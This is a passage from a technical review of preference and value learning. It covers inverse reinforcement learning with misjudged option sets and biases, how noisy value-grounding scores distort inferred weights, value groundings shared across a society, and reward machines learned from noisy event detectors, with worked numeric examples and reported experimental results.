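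The experiments covered several versions of this mistake in four simulated grids with lava and a goal. A simulated person picked the best route from one set of options, while the learner assumed the person was choosing from a different set. Regret is measured against what the learner would have achieved if it had known the real options, so it can be negative.

| Did the person consider the best route? | Options the learner assumes | Mean regret |
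|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so the mistake often made no difference to the route the learner chose. The high mean in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

In those cases, the learner can infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose the person knows of only two routes, which cross 6 and 7 cells of lava, and takes the one with 6. The learner doesn't know about the route with 7 and assumes the person turned down routes with 3 cells and 1 cell. It compares two hypotheses, that each cell of lava is worth −1 to the person and that it is worth +1. With the real options, the exponential model favours dislike of lava by 2.7 to 1. With the assumed options, it favours a liking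 for lava by 160 to 1, because the person seems to have picked the route with the most lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a designer who is unsure should assume too many options rather than too few. In this example, adding the route with 7 cells to the learner's list reduces the odds from 160:1 to 45:1, but the learner still infers that the person likes lava.

The regrets in the first two rows of the table are exact opposites. If the person would pick the same route from either set, swapping the real and assumed sets reverses the sign of the regret. The researchers prove that when the original and swapped versions are equally likely, the average regret is zero. Real mistakes may not balance out. In another test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal and so missed one that avoided the lava entirely. The learner assumed they had rejected that route, and the regret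 was 0.666.

### People who plan with a simplified picture

Someone may overlook an option because their picture of the world is simplified. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give the example of Alice, who wants coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If Alice thinks all the buildings are locked, she will go to the restaurant, and an observer who knows about the unlocked one may conclude that she prefers fast food.

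The researchers turned this into a grid with a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks. Some blocks have notches, which are light blue cells that people can walk through. A simulated person who ignores the notches treats each block as solid. In the hardest case, the person prefers the pink goal but can't reach it without using a notch in two of the three grids, so they go to the yellow goal in those two. A standard learner confidently inferred a preference for yellow. A second learner, which considered both what the person wanted and whether they understood notches, correctly inferred a preference for pink.

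One hundred people then saw the same paths and judged which goal each walker preferred. In the hardest case, 70 percent answered correctly, compared with 98 or 99 percent in the other three. People's answers correlated at 0.970 with the second learner's and 0.757 with the standard learner's. With only four cases, these correlations are weak evidence that people reason like the second learner. The hardest case is stronger evidence, because most people got it right and the standard learner did not.

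Both the participants and the second learner had help. Participants learned from the instructions that some walkers might overlook the notches and that walkers always choose their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. The second learner had only two pictures of the world to choose between, one with notches and one without. Rane and colleagues note that real situations have countless features that a person might be ignoring.

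*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) examines a similar problem with simulated drivers who have limited attention. Standard inverse reinforcement learning wrongly assumes that the drivers notice everything, but the paper notes that some sensible-looking reward function may always fit their behaviour. In its test, the standard learner could add a bonus for driving over patches of ice, so such a learner could mistake a driver who fails to notice ice for one who enjoys driving over it.

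### Biases that help

A bias can make preferences easier to infer if the learner knows about it. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the learner could do no better than guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently if speed mattered enough, and went off the road to overtake the car in front. This was worse driving, but the learner could infer more from it about what the driver wanted. The cosine similarity between one method's estimate of the reward and the true reward was 0.999 with the three-step driver and 0.350 with the seven-step driver, where 1 means the proportions are exactly right.

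The researchers also tested eight kinds of irrationality in small random problems, including optimism, short-sightedness and noise. For seven of them, some degree of the bias made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, in which losses weigh more heavily than gains. These results require the learner to have an exact model of the bias, but an approximate model was often enough to do better than assuming noisy rationality. For example, a learner that correctly modeled the person as short-sighted could still do better if it misjudged how short-sighted they were.

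The learner must still find out which bias a person has, and behaviour alone may not show this. A person who always gets what they want behaves just like someone who wants the opposite and always fails. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that degenerate explanations like these are always available to a learner that tries to infer both the reward and the behavioural model from one set of behaviour and prefers the simplest combination. Biases can also change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier attempts to learn how people fall short of the best choice assumed that people's behaviour stays the same, which isn't true of someone still learning a task.

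Researchers can instead build in what psychologists already know about how people plan. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people plan a limited number of steps ahead and that this number varies with the situation. In a computer game about crossing a road, played by 52 people, the method correctly predicted 64.7 percent of actions, compared with 54.9 percent for a standard method. In a game about overtaking on a highway, played by 47 people, the figures were 71.8 and 62.9 percent. The reward function it learned was consistent with the standard method's, so the improvement seems to have come from a better model of how people plan, with little change in the inferred objective.

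## How do errors in the grounding change the weights people are thought to hold?

A learner with a perfect model of how people choose can still misread their priorities if it scores the options wrongly. Even random errors in the scores for one value bias the fitted weights, making that value look less important than it is and positively correlated values look more important.

Linear regression is the simplest example. Suppose a driver gives each trip an overall rating, and a learner fits weights to predict those ratings as well as possible from a learned grounding function's scores.

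### One noisy score

Take a driver who cares only about efficiency. The rating is w·x, where x is the true efficiency of the trip, plus some unrelated variation. The learned score is x + u, where u is an error that averages zero and has nothing to do with x. Regression picks the weight with the smallest squared prediction errors, which is the covariance of the ratings and the learned score divided by the variance of the learned score. The error adds nothing to the covariance, but it does add to the variance, so

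fitted weight = w · var(x) / (var(x) + var(u))

This shrinking towards zero is called attenuation. Very high learned scores are partly due to upward errors, so those trips get lower ratings than their scores suggest, and the learner underestimates the weight on efficiency. With a true weight of 2, a true score variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.25, the fitted weight is 1.6.

### How weight leaks from one value to another

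Suppose the driver also cares about sustainability, with weights of 2 for efficiency and 1 for sustainability, as in the earlier example. Both true scores are scaled to have variance 1, and their correlation is r. Fast roads tend to save fuel, so r might be 0.8. The learner scores sustainability perfectly, but its efficiency score contains an independent error with variance t.

With two scores, a regression credits efficiency only with what sustainability cannot already predict. Removing the predictable part of true efficiency leaves a variance of 1 − r², but the error keeps its full variance t. The attenuation formula therefore becomes

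fitted weight on efficiency = w₁(1 − r²) / (1 − r² + t)

With r = 0.8, only 0.36 of the score's variance is left. The error variance, which was a quarter of the score's full variance, is more than two-thirds of what remains, so the inferred weight falls from 2 to 1.18 instead of to 1.6.

The lost weight does not simply disappear. Sustainable trips still get high ratings, partly because they are usually efficient too, and the fitted weights have to reproduce that pattern. Sustainability therefore gains r times whatever efficiency loses:

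fitted weight on sustainability = w₂ + w₁rt / (1 − r² + t)

The table shows the result for several sizes of error. The third column assumes normally distributed scores and errors.

| Error variance t | Correlation of learned and true efficiency | Pairs of trips the learned score puts in the right order | Fitted weight on efficiency | Fitted weight on sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 2 | 1 |
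| 0.1 | 0.95 | 90% | 1.57 | 1.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 85% | 1.18 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 75% | 0.53 | 2.18 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 50% | 0 | 2.60 |

With an error variance of 0.25, the driver seems to care more about sustainability than efficiency, although the driver actually gives efficiency twice the weight. In this example, the inferred order of the two values reverses when the correlation drops below about 0.94, so a correlation of 0.89 is too low, though it would satisfy many people who build such scores.

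Checking how well the weights predict new ratings would not reveal the mistake. With the noisy scores, the fitted weights leave 7 percent of the variation in the driver's true preferences unexplained, while the driver's real weights leave 12 percent. The wrong weights predict better as long as the scores stay noisy and the two values stay correlated, but they fail when that changes. Suppose an engineer repairs the efficiency score but keeps the weights, and the driver must choose between two trips. The first is one unit better on efficiency and one unit worse on sustainability than the second. The driver prefers the first trip by 1, but the fitted weights rate it 0.48 below the second.

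The last row of the table describes a learner that effectively has no efficiency score, since a score with infinite noise carries no information. The learner then gives sustainability a weight of 2.6, which is its true weight of 1 plus 0.8 times efficiency's true weight of 2. A driver who did not care about sustainability at all would still appear to give it a weight of 1.6. The same mistake occurred with the medical records that omitted blood pressure, where the recorded treatment got credit for the effect of an unrecorded cause.

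If both scores are equally noisy, the inferred weights move closer together but keep their order. With an independent error variance of 0.25 in each score, the weights are 1.54 and 1.09. The order reverses in the table because only the more important value's score is noisy. Values that are hard to measure, such as professionalism, are therefore underweighted relative to values that a fuel gauge or a clock can measure, even for people who care most about the hard-to-measure ones.

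### Choices instead of ratings

Most learners are trained on choices, not ratings. Yang, McFowland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables* that the same argument applies, because a logistic model of choice is a linear model in which we see only whether the outcome is above or below zero. In the Bradley-Terry model, that outcome is the difference in reward between two options plus some randomness.

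Suppose the scores in the example are now differences between two trips, and we fit a logistic model to the driver's choices. If scores and errors are normally distributed, the ratio between the fitted weights is the same as in the regression, so their order still reverses. But both weights are a little smaller than in the regression, about 1.1 and 1.5. Errors in the grounding obscure part of the driver's reasons, so the choices look more random than they are, and a logistic model represents randomness with smaller weights.

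Leaving out a value also does more harm in a logistic choice model than in a linear regression, where it doesn't bias the other weights if the missing value is uncorrelated with the remaining values. In the logistic model, leaving out efficiency would shrink the weight on sustainability by about a third even if the two were uncorrelated.

Inverse reinforcement learning fits its weights to whole trips, but the problem is similar. The maximum-entropy loop adjusts the weights until the policy collects as much of each learned score as the driver does. Each error in the score is tied to a particular road segment, so it repeats every time the driver uses that segment.

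### Why more choices do not help

Attenuation depends on the variance of the error, not on the number of ratings. Collecting more ratings therefore narrows the confidence interval and makes the estimate look more certain, but doesn't bring it closer to the true weight. Suppose the ratings in the example also contain random variation with a variance of 1. A typical 95 percent confidence interval for the efficiency weight then runs from 0.86 to 1.50 with 100 ratings, and from 1.15 to 1.21 with 10,000. Neither interval contains the true weight of 2.

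Social scientists have the same problem when they use a machine-learning model to measure something, such as the tone of a speech, and then put the measurements into a regression. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, simulated this with artificial documents and a true weight of −2. With medium noise, the typical error in the fitted weight was 0.68 whether they used 5,000, 20,000 or 50,000 documents.

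More information about each observation reduces the error in the fitted weight. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024) derive this in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* for an index that measures economic uncertainty by the share of newspaper articles about it each month. Suppose the true share varies around 10 percent with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. An index based on 100 articles a month cuts the fitted weight in half, and one based on 1,000 articles cuts it by 9 percent. Adding more months doesn't change either figure.

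They also prove that the bias reaches variables measured without error if these correlate with the noisy one. The leak of bias from efficiency to sustainability is an example. When the bias and the sampling error are of similar size, the usual confidence intervals have the right width but are centred on the wrong value, although researchers who worry about machine-generated variables tend to focus on the width.

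Their analysis implies that a larger dataset needs a better grounding. If the number of choices grows a hundredfold, the sampling error falls to a tenth. The variance of the grounding error must also fall to a tenth to keep the bias from growing relative to the sampling error.

The effect also appears in real data. Battaglia and colleagues studied how wages in job advertisements relate to remote work, which a highly accurate language-model classifier had detected in the text. They estimated the relationship separately for each occupation, and most of the ordinary estimates fell outside the bias-corrected confidence intervals. Canen and Enamorado reanalysed a study of more than half a million speeches in the German parliament, which had found that speeches on topics associated with women drew fewer reactions. For most outcomes, the effect was 50 to 100 percent larger after correction. That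 figure depends on errors being independent across speeches. In a simulation where all documents shared an error, their correction removed little of the bias.

### Errors that do not behave like noise

A learned score can also make a weight too large. Yang and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. They invented an outcome in which the true number of rentals had a weight of 0.5. When they fitted a regression for this outcome using the predicted rentals instead of the true ones, the fitted weight was above 0.5 on average.

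This probably happens because averaging pulls predictions towards the middle. A grounding function trained to minimise its prediction error does the same, because the safest guess is close to the average when the evidence is weak. If a score is exactly 0.8 times the true one, the fitted weight has to be 1.25 times as large to compensate.

This compression can cancel the attenuation of a single score, but it does not stop weight from leaking from one score to another. In the example with an error variance of 0.25, the best guess of a trip's efficiency from the noisy score alone is 0.8 times that score. Using this guess gives the correct efficiency weight of 2 for a driver who cares only about efficiency. For the driver who also cares about sustainability, the inferred weight on efficiency is 1.48 and the weight on sustainability stays at 1.66, so their order is still wrong.

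Yang and colleagues prove that errors in yes-or-no scores always depend on the truth, since a true 1 can only be misread as 0 and vice versa. Suppose 10 percent of trips are dangerous, and a classifier correctly labels 95 percent of dangerous trips and 95 percent of safe ones. Of every 1,000 trips, it correctly flags 95 as dangerous and wrongly flags 45. About a third of the flagged trips are therefore safe, and the fitted weight on danger shrinks by about a third. If only 1 percent of trips are dangerous, the same classifier shrinks the weight by 84 percent. Battaglia and colleagues find that when errors are rare, the bias is proportional to the rate of false alarms, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to its size.

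Errors in a learned score are most misleading when they correlate with another value. Suppose the people who judge efficiency also give some credit for sustainability, so that the learned efficiency score is true efficiency plus 0.3 times true sustainability, with no noise. This score correlates 0.99 with true efficiency. The learner gives it a weight of 2, which already counts sustainability with a weight of 0.6, so it gives the separate sustainability score a weight of only 0.4 instead of 1. The combined reward is exactly right for every trip, and the learner predicts every rating as well as it would with perfect scores, but its weights understate how much the driver cares about sustainability.

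### The firefighter test

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested how much an imperfect grounding changes the inferred weights. Their simulated fire has 1,200 states and seven actions, and a rule-based table scores every combination between −1 and 1 on professionalism and on proximity. They simulated six firefighters with different weights on the two values. They inferred each firefighter's weights twice, once using the true scores and once using the learned ones, so any difference between the two results comes from the grounding. They repeated the experiment ten times.

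They tested the learned grounding by combining the two scores using each firefighter's true weights and checking which of two random trajectories had the higher total. They counted totals within 0.04 of each other as ties.

| True weights (professionalism, proximity) | Agreement between learned and true grounding | Weights inferred with the learned grounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 98.7% | 0.001, 1.000 |
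| 0.2, 0.8 | 98.7% | 0.201, 0.800 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 99.2% | 0.401, 0.601 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 99.1% | 0.601, 0.401 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 99.4% | 0.800, 0.201 |
| 1, 0 | 99.5% | 1.000, 0.002 |

The method recovered every weight to three decimal places with the true grounding, and no weight changed by more than 0.002 when the learned grounding was used instead. The resulting preferences between random trajectories were correct at least 99.2 percent of the time, and the policies earned nearly the same true scores as the firefighters' own.

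The errors did little harm mainly because the grounding was very accurate. If the errors were independent noise and the scores normally distributed, 98.7 percent agreement would mean an error variance of about 0.0017 times that of the score. By the attenuation formula, this would shrink a single weight by 0.2 percent. The driver example used an error variance about 150 times as large. The firefighter result is therefore roughly what the formula predicts for a small error, and is not evidence that larger errors are also harmless.

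Several features of the design helped make the grounding accurate. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used 10,000 error-free comparisons for each value, and the trajectories came from agents that took a random action 80 percent of the time, which spread the data over many states. The network could only produce scores between −1 and 1, the same range as the true scores, so the two values were unlikely to end up in different units.

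The two values also lead to different behaviour. The firefighter who cares only about professionalism averages 4.91 on professionalism and 2.92 on proximity, while the one who cares only about proximity averages 4.25 and 3.50. The learner can therefore distinguish the two motives, so little of the weight on one can be wrongly assigned to the other. On the simulated Shanghai roads, where the values overlap much more, some inferred weights were far off even with an almost perfect grounding.

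Learning from real firefighters would be harder, because a team would have to estimate from a limited number of recorded fires how often they take each action, while this learner had the exact frequencies. The simulated firefighters also follow the learner's behavioural model exactly, and their preferences really are a weighted sum of the two values.

The researchers also did not deliberately make the grounding worse or give it errors that correlate with the other value. Correlated errors can distort the weights much more than independent ones at the same level of agreement. In the driver example, independent noise that leaves 98.7 percent of pairs in the right order moves each weight by less than 0.01. If the efficiency score instead includes just enough sustainability to produce the same 98.7 percent, the weight on sustainability falls from 1 to 0.86. An agreement rate cannot distinguish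 these two cases. For the firefighters, the equivalent would be judges who rate a daring rescue as more professional because it saves lives.

### When people mean different things

So far, we have assumed that each value has one correct score, which the learner gets wrong. People may also disagree about what the correct score is. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of a shared grounding may fail in a multicultural society. If a person means something else by a value, the shared score is an inaccurate measure of what they mean, and the same arithmetic applies to their inferred weights.

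Suppose Ana and Ben both give fairness a weight of 2 and efficiency a weight of 1 when they choose between ways of organising their work. Ana and most of their colleagues take fairness to mean a balance of give and take, while Ben takes it to mean an equal division of the workload. Each score is scaled to have a variance of 1, and the two kinds of fairness have a correlation of 0.5. Ana's kind is uncorrelated with efficiency, but Ben's has a correlation of −0.4 with it, because an equal division often wastes people's skills.

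A learner that scores fairness as Ana understands it correctly infers that her weights are 2 for fairness and 1 for efficiency. For Ben, it infers 1 and 0.2, as if he cared half as much about fairness as she does and hardly at all about efficiency. When he accepts a less efficient plan because it divides the work equally, the learner's fairness score shows no gain that would explain the sacrifice, so it infers a low weight for efficiency. A machine acting on these weights might offer him an inefficient plan that he also finds unfair.

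Observing more of Ben's choices would only confirm the wrong weights. Asking him which of two plans is fairer would reveal the problem, because he would disagree with the shared score on about a third of all pairs. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues collect such answers in their paper on societies. Each person compares pairs of trajectories on each value separately and also says which they prefer overall. The algorithm learns one grounding for everyone and sorts people into groups, each with its own weights. It repeatedly collects new comparisons of trajectories that its current policies produce.

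The researchers define coherence to measure how well the shared grounding fits a society. For one value, coherence is 1 minus the share of a person's comparisons that the shared grounding orders differently, averaged over all the people. Training prioritizes coherence over fitting the groups' weights, to discourage distortions of a value's meaning that would help explain somebody's overall choices. A similar measure, representativeness, shows how well the weights of each person's group reproduce that person's overall preferences.

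They tested the algorithm on a smaller version of the fire, with 15 simulated people. They also tested it, with 28 simulated people, on a car that must balance reaching its destination against pedestrian safety and a comfortable ride. The table compares the algorithm with an existing method that also learns a score for each value but does not form groups while learning. The figures are averages over ten runs, measured on comparisons that were not used in training.

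| | New method | Existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Fire: coherence on professionalism | 96.7% | 86.3% |
| Fire: coherence on proximity | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| Fire: overall preferences | 96.8% | 92.2% |
| Car: coherence on achievement | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| Car: coherence on safety | 88.3% | 75.0% |
| Car: coherence on comfort | 74.8% | 64.9% |
| Car: overall preferences | 90.8% | 89.0% |

The new method's grounding was more accurate on every value, though the difference on achievement was negligible. The car results also show that a method can get most overall preferences right even when its grounding is inaccurate. The existing method got 89 percent of overall preferences right but misjudged comfort in more than a third of comparisons. The weights may have compensated for the bad comfort score, or comfort may have decided few of the overall choices.

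In these experiments, the simulated people in each society shared one true grounding and differed only in their weights, so every shortfall in coherence came from learning errors, not from disagreement about meaning. In a real society, a coherence of 75 percent could mean that the algorithm had learned comfort badly, or that people disagree about what comfort is.

High coherence does not prove that everyone agrees either, because it is an average. If Ben is the only one of 20 colleagues who disagrees with the shared meaning of fairness, and the learned score fits the other 19 perfectly, coherence is still 98 percent. The algorithm would then put Ben in the group whose weights best fit his choices. Reporting coherence for each person would show that he is an exception before anyone interpreted his weights.

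Letting the weights vary more can further hide errors in the grounding. *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems* (Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt, 2025) proposes a design in which each person's weights also depend on the context, such as whether a trip is for business or leisure, while everyone keeps the same grounding. People's priorities probably do change in this way. But if the shared safety score is less accurate at night, or if people mean something different by safety after dark, the learner can wrongly infer that they care less about safety at night. The paper leaves groundings that differ between people or contexts to future work.

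A shared grounding lets us compare Ana's and Ben's weights, but the comparison is wrong about Ben. Giving each person their own grounding would correct his weights but make them harder to compare with Ana's. Both people would have a weight of 2 on fairness, but the two numbers would refer to different things, possibly in different units. A learner could therefore describe each person correctly without being able to determine which of them cares more about fairness.

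## What happens when the events that define a task are detected wrongly?

Some objectives depend on the order of events, so no weighted sum of scores for separate steps can express them. If a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office, arriving at the office is worth something only if the robot has already picked up the coffee, so its position alone does not determine the reward.

A reward machine adds the missing memory by dividing a task into stages and listing which events move the task from one stage to another and what reward each transition earns. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the coffee task. The robot moves around a 12-by-9 grid with two coffee stations, one office and some decorations it must avoid.

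| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Coffee and office in the same step | Done | 1 |
| Has coffee | Office | Done | 1 |
| Either | Decoration | Failed | −1 |

Any other event leaves the stage unchanged. The stage and the robot's position together determine the reward, so standard reinforcement learning methods work again.

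The machine takes events as input, but a robot has only raw data such as positions and camera images. A labelling function maps each step to the set of events that occurred in it. A grounding function plays the same role for values, and both functions can be wrong.

### Why a good detector can be wrong about a rare event

Suppose the robot's coffee detector is 99 percent accurate. It misses 1 percent of real visits to a coffee station, and it has a false-positive rate of 1 percent, so it reports coffee in one of every hundred steps spent elsewhere. If the robot is equally likely to be in any of the 108 cells, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a report is true:

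P(coffee | report) = (0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

In 10,800 steps, the robot spends about 200 at a coffee station, where its 99 percent accurate detector gives 198 correct reports. It spends the other 10,600 elsewhere and gets 106 false ones, so about a third of all coffee reports are false. An office detector with the same accuracy is right only 48 percent of the time when it reports an office, because there is only one office. If the coffee detector were 95 percent accurate, its coffee reports would be right 26 percent of the time.

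### How one false event spoils an episode

On a 20-step walk to the coffee station, the 99 percent detector has an 18 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm. If the robot treats a false alarm as true, the machine moves to "has coffee", and no event moves it back. The robot then goes to the office empty-handed, where the machine moves to "done". A single wrong event changes how every later step is rewarded, whereas a wrong score at one step of a weighted sum changes the total by the size of that error.

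A missed event does less damage in this task, because the robot can stay at the coffee station until the detector reports it. Missing an event that the task forbids, such as driving through a red light, would be worse.

False events also mislead a learner that infers the task from past episodes. Suppose that in one episode, the robot collects coffee, passes a location B and reaches the office, and the task succeeds. In another, the detector falsely reports coffee, the robot goes straight to the office, and the task does not succeed. Both episodes are labelled as coffee followed by the office, so a learner that trusts the labels finds only one difference between them, the visit to B. The simplest machine that fits both is "go to B, then to the office", which leaves out the coffee. Further episodes may rule out this machine, but the learner will also meet episodes with identical labels and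 different outcomes, which no machine can fit.

### Learning a machine from doubtful events

Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, learns the machine while training a policy to use it. It keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each stage. After the first coffee report in the example, the belief is 35 percent "no coffee" and 65 percent "has coffee". At each step, for every combination of current stage and possible events, the method multiplies their probabilities and adds the product to the new probability of the stage that the combination leads to. The policy receives the belief along with the robot's observations.

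To learn the machine, Prob-IRM draws ten possible versions of each recorded episode. An event with a probability of 0.65 appears in six or seven of them on average, and one with a probability of 0.01 hardly ever appears. Each distinct version becomes a training example, with a penalty for any machine that fails to explain it. The penalty grows with the number of times the version was drawn, so unlikely versions have little effect. A logic-programming system called ILASP then searches for the machine with the lowest sum of its size and penalties.

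The method depends on having many episodes, with more true reports than false ones among them. It does not correct individual episodes. If a false report of coffee has a probability of 0.65, coffee still appears in most versions of that episode.

Prob-IRM decides when to learn a new machine by comparing the current machine's predictions with how episodes ended, which it treats as certain. The error for an episode is −log p, where p is the probability the current machine gave to the actual outcome. When the average error exceeds 0.6, equivalent to a p of about 55 percent, ILASP searches again. The new machine replaces the old one only if it scores better on the examples, and policy training then starts afresh. Because a trained policy tends to repeat the same few paths, Prob-IRM also generates examples from the current machine, at a quarter of the usual weight. These preserve rare but valid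 ways to do the task, though they could also preserve the old machine's mistakes.

The reward also depends on the belief. The reward for each step is the increase in the probability that the task is done, minus the increase in the probability that it has failed. Potential shaping adds a bonus for progress. Suppose the stages "no coffee", "has coffee" and "done" have potentials of 2, 3 and 4, and the discount factor is 0.99. Moving from "no coffee" to "has coffee" with certainty gives a bonus of 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97. If the probability of having coffee rises only from 0 to 0.65, the average potential becomes 2.65 and the bonus is 0.62.

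### How well it works

The researchers tested Prob-IRM on three tasks in the office grid and three in WaterWorld, where the agent steers a ball among twelve moving coloured balls and must touch certain colours in a set order. They compared it with ISA, an earlier method that learns a machine but treats the labels as correct, and with a neural network with memory but no machine. A fourth agent had a correct, handwritten machine.

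Noise affected only the detectors for the first event a task required, at confidence levels of 100, 90 and 80 percent. Confidence here is the probability that a report is true, not the detector's accuracy. With two coffee stations in 108 cells, a detector must be right in about 99.5 percent of steps to reach 80 percent confidence.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA, which trusts the labels | Network with memory |
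|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Solved at every level | Good without noise, much worse with it | Never reliable |
| Coffee and mail, then office | Solved at every level | Good without noise, even worse with it | Failed |
| Four locations in order | Solved at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | Good without noise, failed with it | Failed |
| Red, green, blue | Solved at every level | Good without noise, much worse with it | Much slower |
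| Red before green, blue at any time | Solved at every level | Worse with noise | Slower, but solved |
| Red, green, blue, cyan | Solved at every level | Failed even without noise | Failed |

Prob-IRM usually did about as well as the agent with the handwritten machine, although it often took longer because it had to learn the machine first. ISA's failure on the last task is weak evidence about the effects of noise, because the researchers attribute it to their training setup, which gave ISA so many conflicting examples at once that its search ran out of time.

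In one test where all the detectors for the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the handwritten one. The handwritten machine lets the robot finish in a single step if it detects coffee and the office together. Because both detectors are noisy, every step slightly raises the estimated probability that the task is done, and the episode ends early once the estimated probability of being done or having failed reaches 0.5. With the learned machine, this false probability grew more slowly.

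At 80 percent confidence, Prob-IRM did well on sequences of up to three locations, less well with four and much worse with five. If five reports are each 80 percent likely to be true, all five are true only about a third of the time, so few of the learner's examples of success are free of errors. With four locations at this confidence level, the search for a reward machine took 27 percent of the training time on average and up to 75 percent.

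Other tests changed parts of the method:

- Treating every event above a fixed probability as certain worked with a threshold of 70 percent. With a threshold of 90 percent, the learner rejected every report and learned nothing, because the reports were only 80 percent likely to be true.
- Without extra weight for rare outcomes, the first machine learned for the coffee task only avoided decorations. A random policy hits decorations much more often than it delivers coffee.
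- When the penalties for unexplained examples were too low, ILASP chose machines that were too simple to solve the coffee and mail task reliably.
- Reward shaping sped up learning but made little difference to the final result.

The researchers also replaced the artificial noise with detectors trained on 1,000 random episodes. These were fairly good at detecting coffee but poor at detecting decorations, with average F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.59. (F1 combines the share of real events detected with the share of detections that are correct.) Prob-IRM did slightly worse than the handwritten machine, and neither led to the best possible behaviour. An earlier version of the method, which Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) described in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, was tested only in grid worlds.

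### Where the learned machine can still be wrong

Even with perfect detectors, Prob-IRM may not learn the intended task. Suppose the task is to visit the coffee station and then the office, but the only route to the office passes the coffee station. Every successful episode then contains both events, and Prob-IRM learns the smaller machine, "go to the office", which works only as long as there is no other route. Parac and colleagues note that detection errors may occasionally help by separating events that otherwise always occur together.

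The method can also switch back and forth between wrong machines. Suppose a robot can finish a task at either A or B, each rule in the machine carries a penalty of 6, and the penalties for failing to recognise the examples add up to 10. If A and B are equally common in the examples, leaving out B adds a penalty of 5, which is less than the 6 for a second rule, so the learner keeps a machine that recognises only A. If B becomes more common, the learner may switch to a machine that recognises only B, and later switch back. The researchers think endless switching is unlikely in practice, because each switch requires more new episodes than the last. In their example, the hundredth machine would take about 500 million episodes.

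A third problem is that the belief update treats each repeated report from the same cell as a separate chance that coffee was there, although the cell either has a coffee station or doesn't. If a robot stays in the cell where it got the 65 percent coffee report and the labelling function keeps giving the same probability, its belief that it has coffee rises to 88 percent and then 96 percent. Parac and colleagues found that this error had little effect in their experiments, but it can cause complete failure elsewhere.

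### Predicting the stage instead of the events

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) compares this way of updating the belief with two alternatives. The methods behave differently in three of the paper's tasks. In the first, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but can't reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite. If a cell has a 30 percent chance of containing gold, updating the belief separately after each dig gives a probability of 1 − 0.7ᵏ that the robot has dug up gold after k digs in that cell. This probability is 51 percent after two digs and 97 percent after ten, while the true probability stays at 30 percent.

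In the second task, a car must pass a traffic light that it cannot see when reversing. In the third task, a robot must make sure three kitchen chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one in three chance of being done already, but the robot cannot check from outside the kitchen. After ten steps outside, separate updates put the probability that all three are done at 95 percent, when the true figure is 4 percent.

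| Method | Gold | Traffic light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the likeliest events as certain | Digs up pyrite and leaves | Reverses through red lights | Does the chores |
| Update the belief separately at each step | Digs repeatedly in the same places | Waits for green | Wanders outside |
| Predict the stage from the whole history | Digs in several places | Waits for green | Does the chores |

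The first method succeeds in the kitchen for the wrong reason. Each chore on its own is probably not done, so the robot assumes that none are done and goes in to check.

The third method trains a neural network to predict the machine's stage directly from everything the robot has observed. Such a network can learn that ten looks at the same cell do not amount to ten pieces of evidence. In the gold task, the researchers used a handwritten rule that counts only the first dig in each cell. The network can also correct earlier estimates. Suppose a robot assigns a 50 percent probability to an event having happened, then observes that it has not. If the machine cannot return to the earlier stage, separate updates can never bring the probability below 50 percent, but a network that uses the whole history can. Li and colleagues prove that when the robot cannot observe everything, only this third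 method can always produce the correct belief.

Policies trained with stage prediction did about as well as policies with access to the true events. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) found a similar result in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, where the network and the policy learned together. But the stage-prediction network needs training data labelled with the true stages, which came from 2,000 episodes per task in the 2024 experiments. It also works for only one machine, whereas a coffee detector is useful in any task that involves coffee. Prob-IRM has neither true labels nor a fixed machine, so it uses the separate updates despite their flaw.

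### When the learner cannot see the demonstrator clearly

Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem when the learner has only a noisy record of what someone did. Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, consider a robot that must learn another robot's patrol route mostly from the sound of its movement. The learner could work out the likeliest route and treat it as fact, but that works badly when there is a lot of noise. Instead, they average the features over all possible routes:

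f̂ = Σ P(τ | sounds) f(τ)

The learner then fits the weights to this average using the maximum-entropy method. For example, a blurred GPS record that is 70 percent likely to show a motorway trip would count as 0.7 of a motorway trip and 0.3 of a trip through the city.

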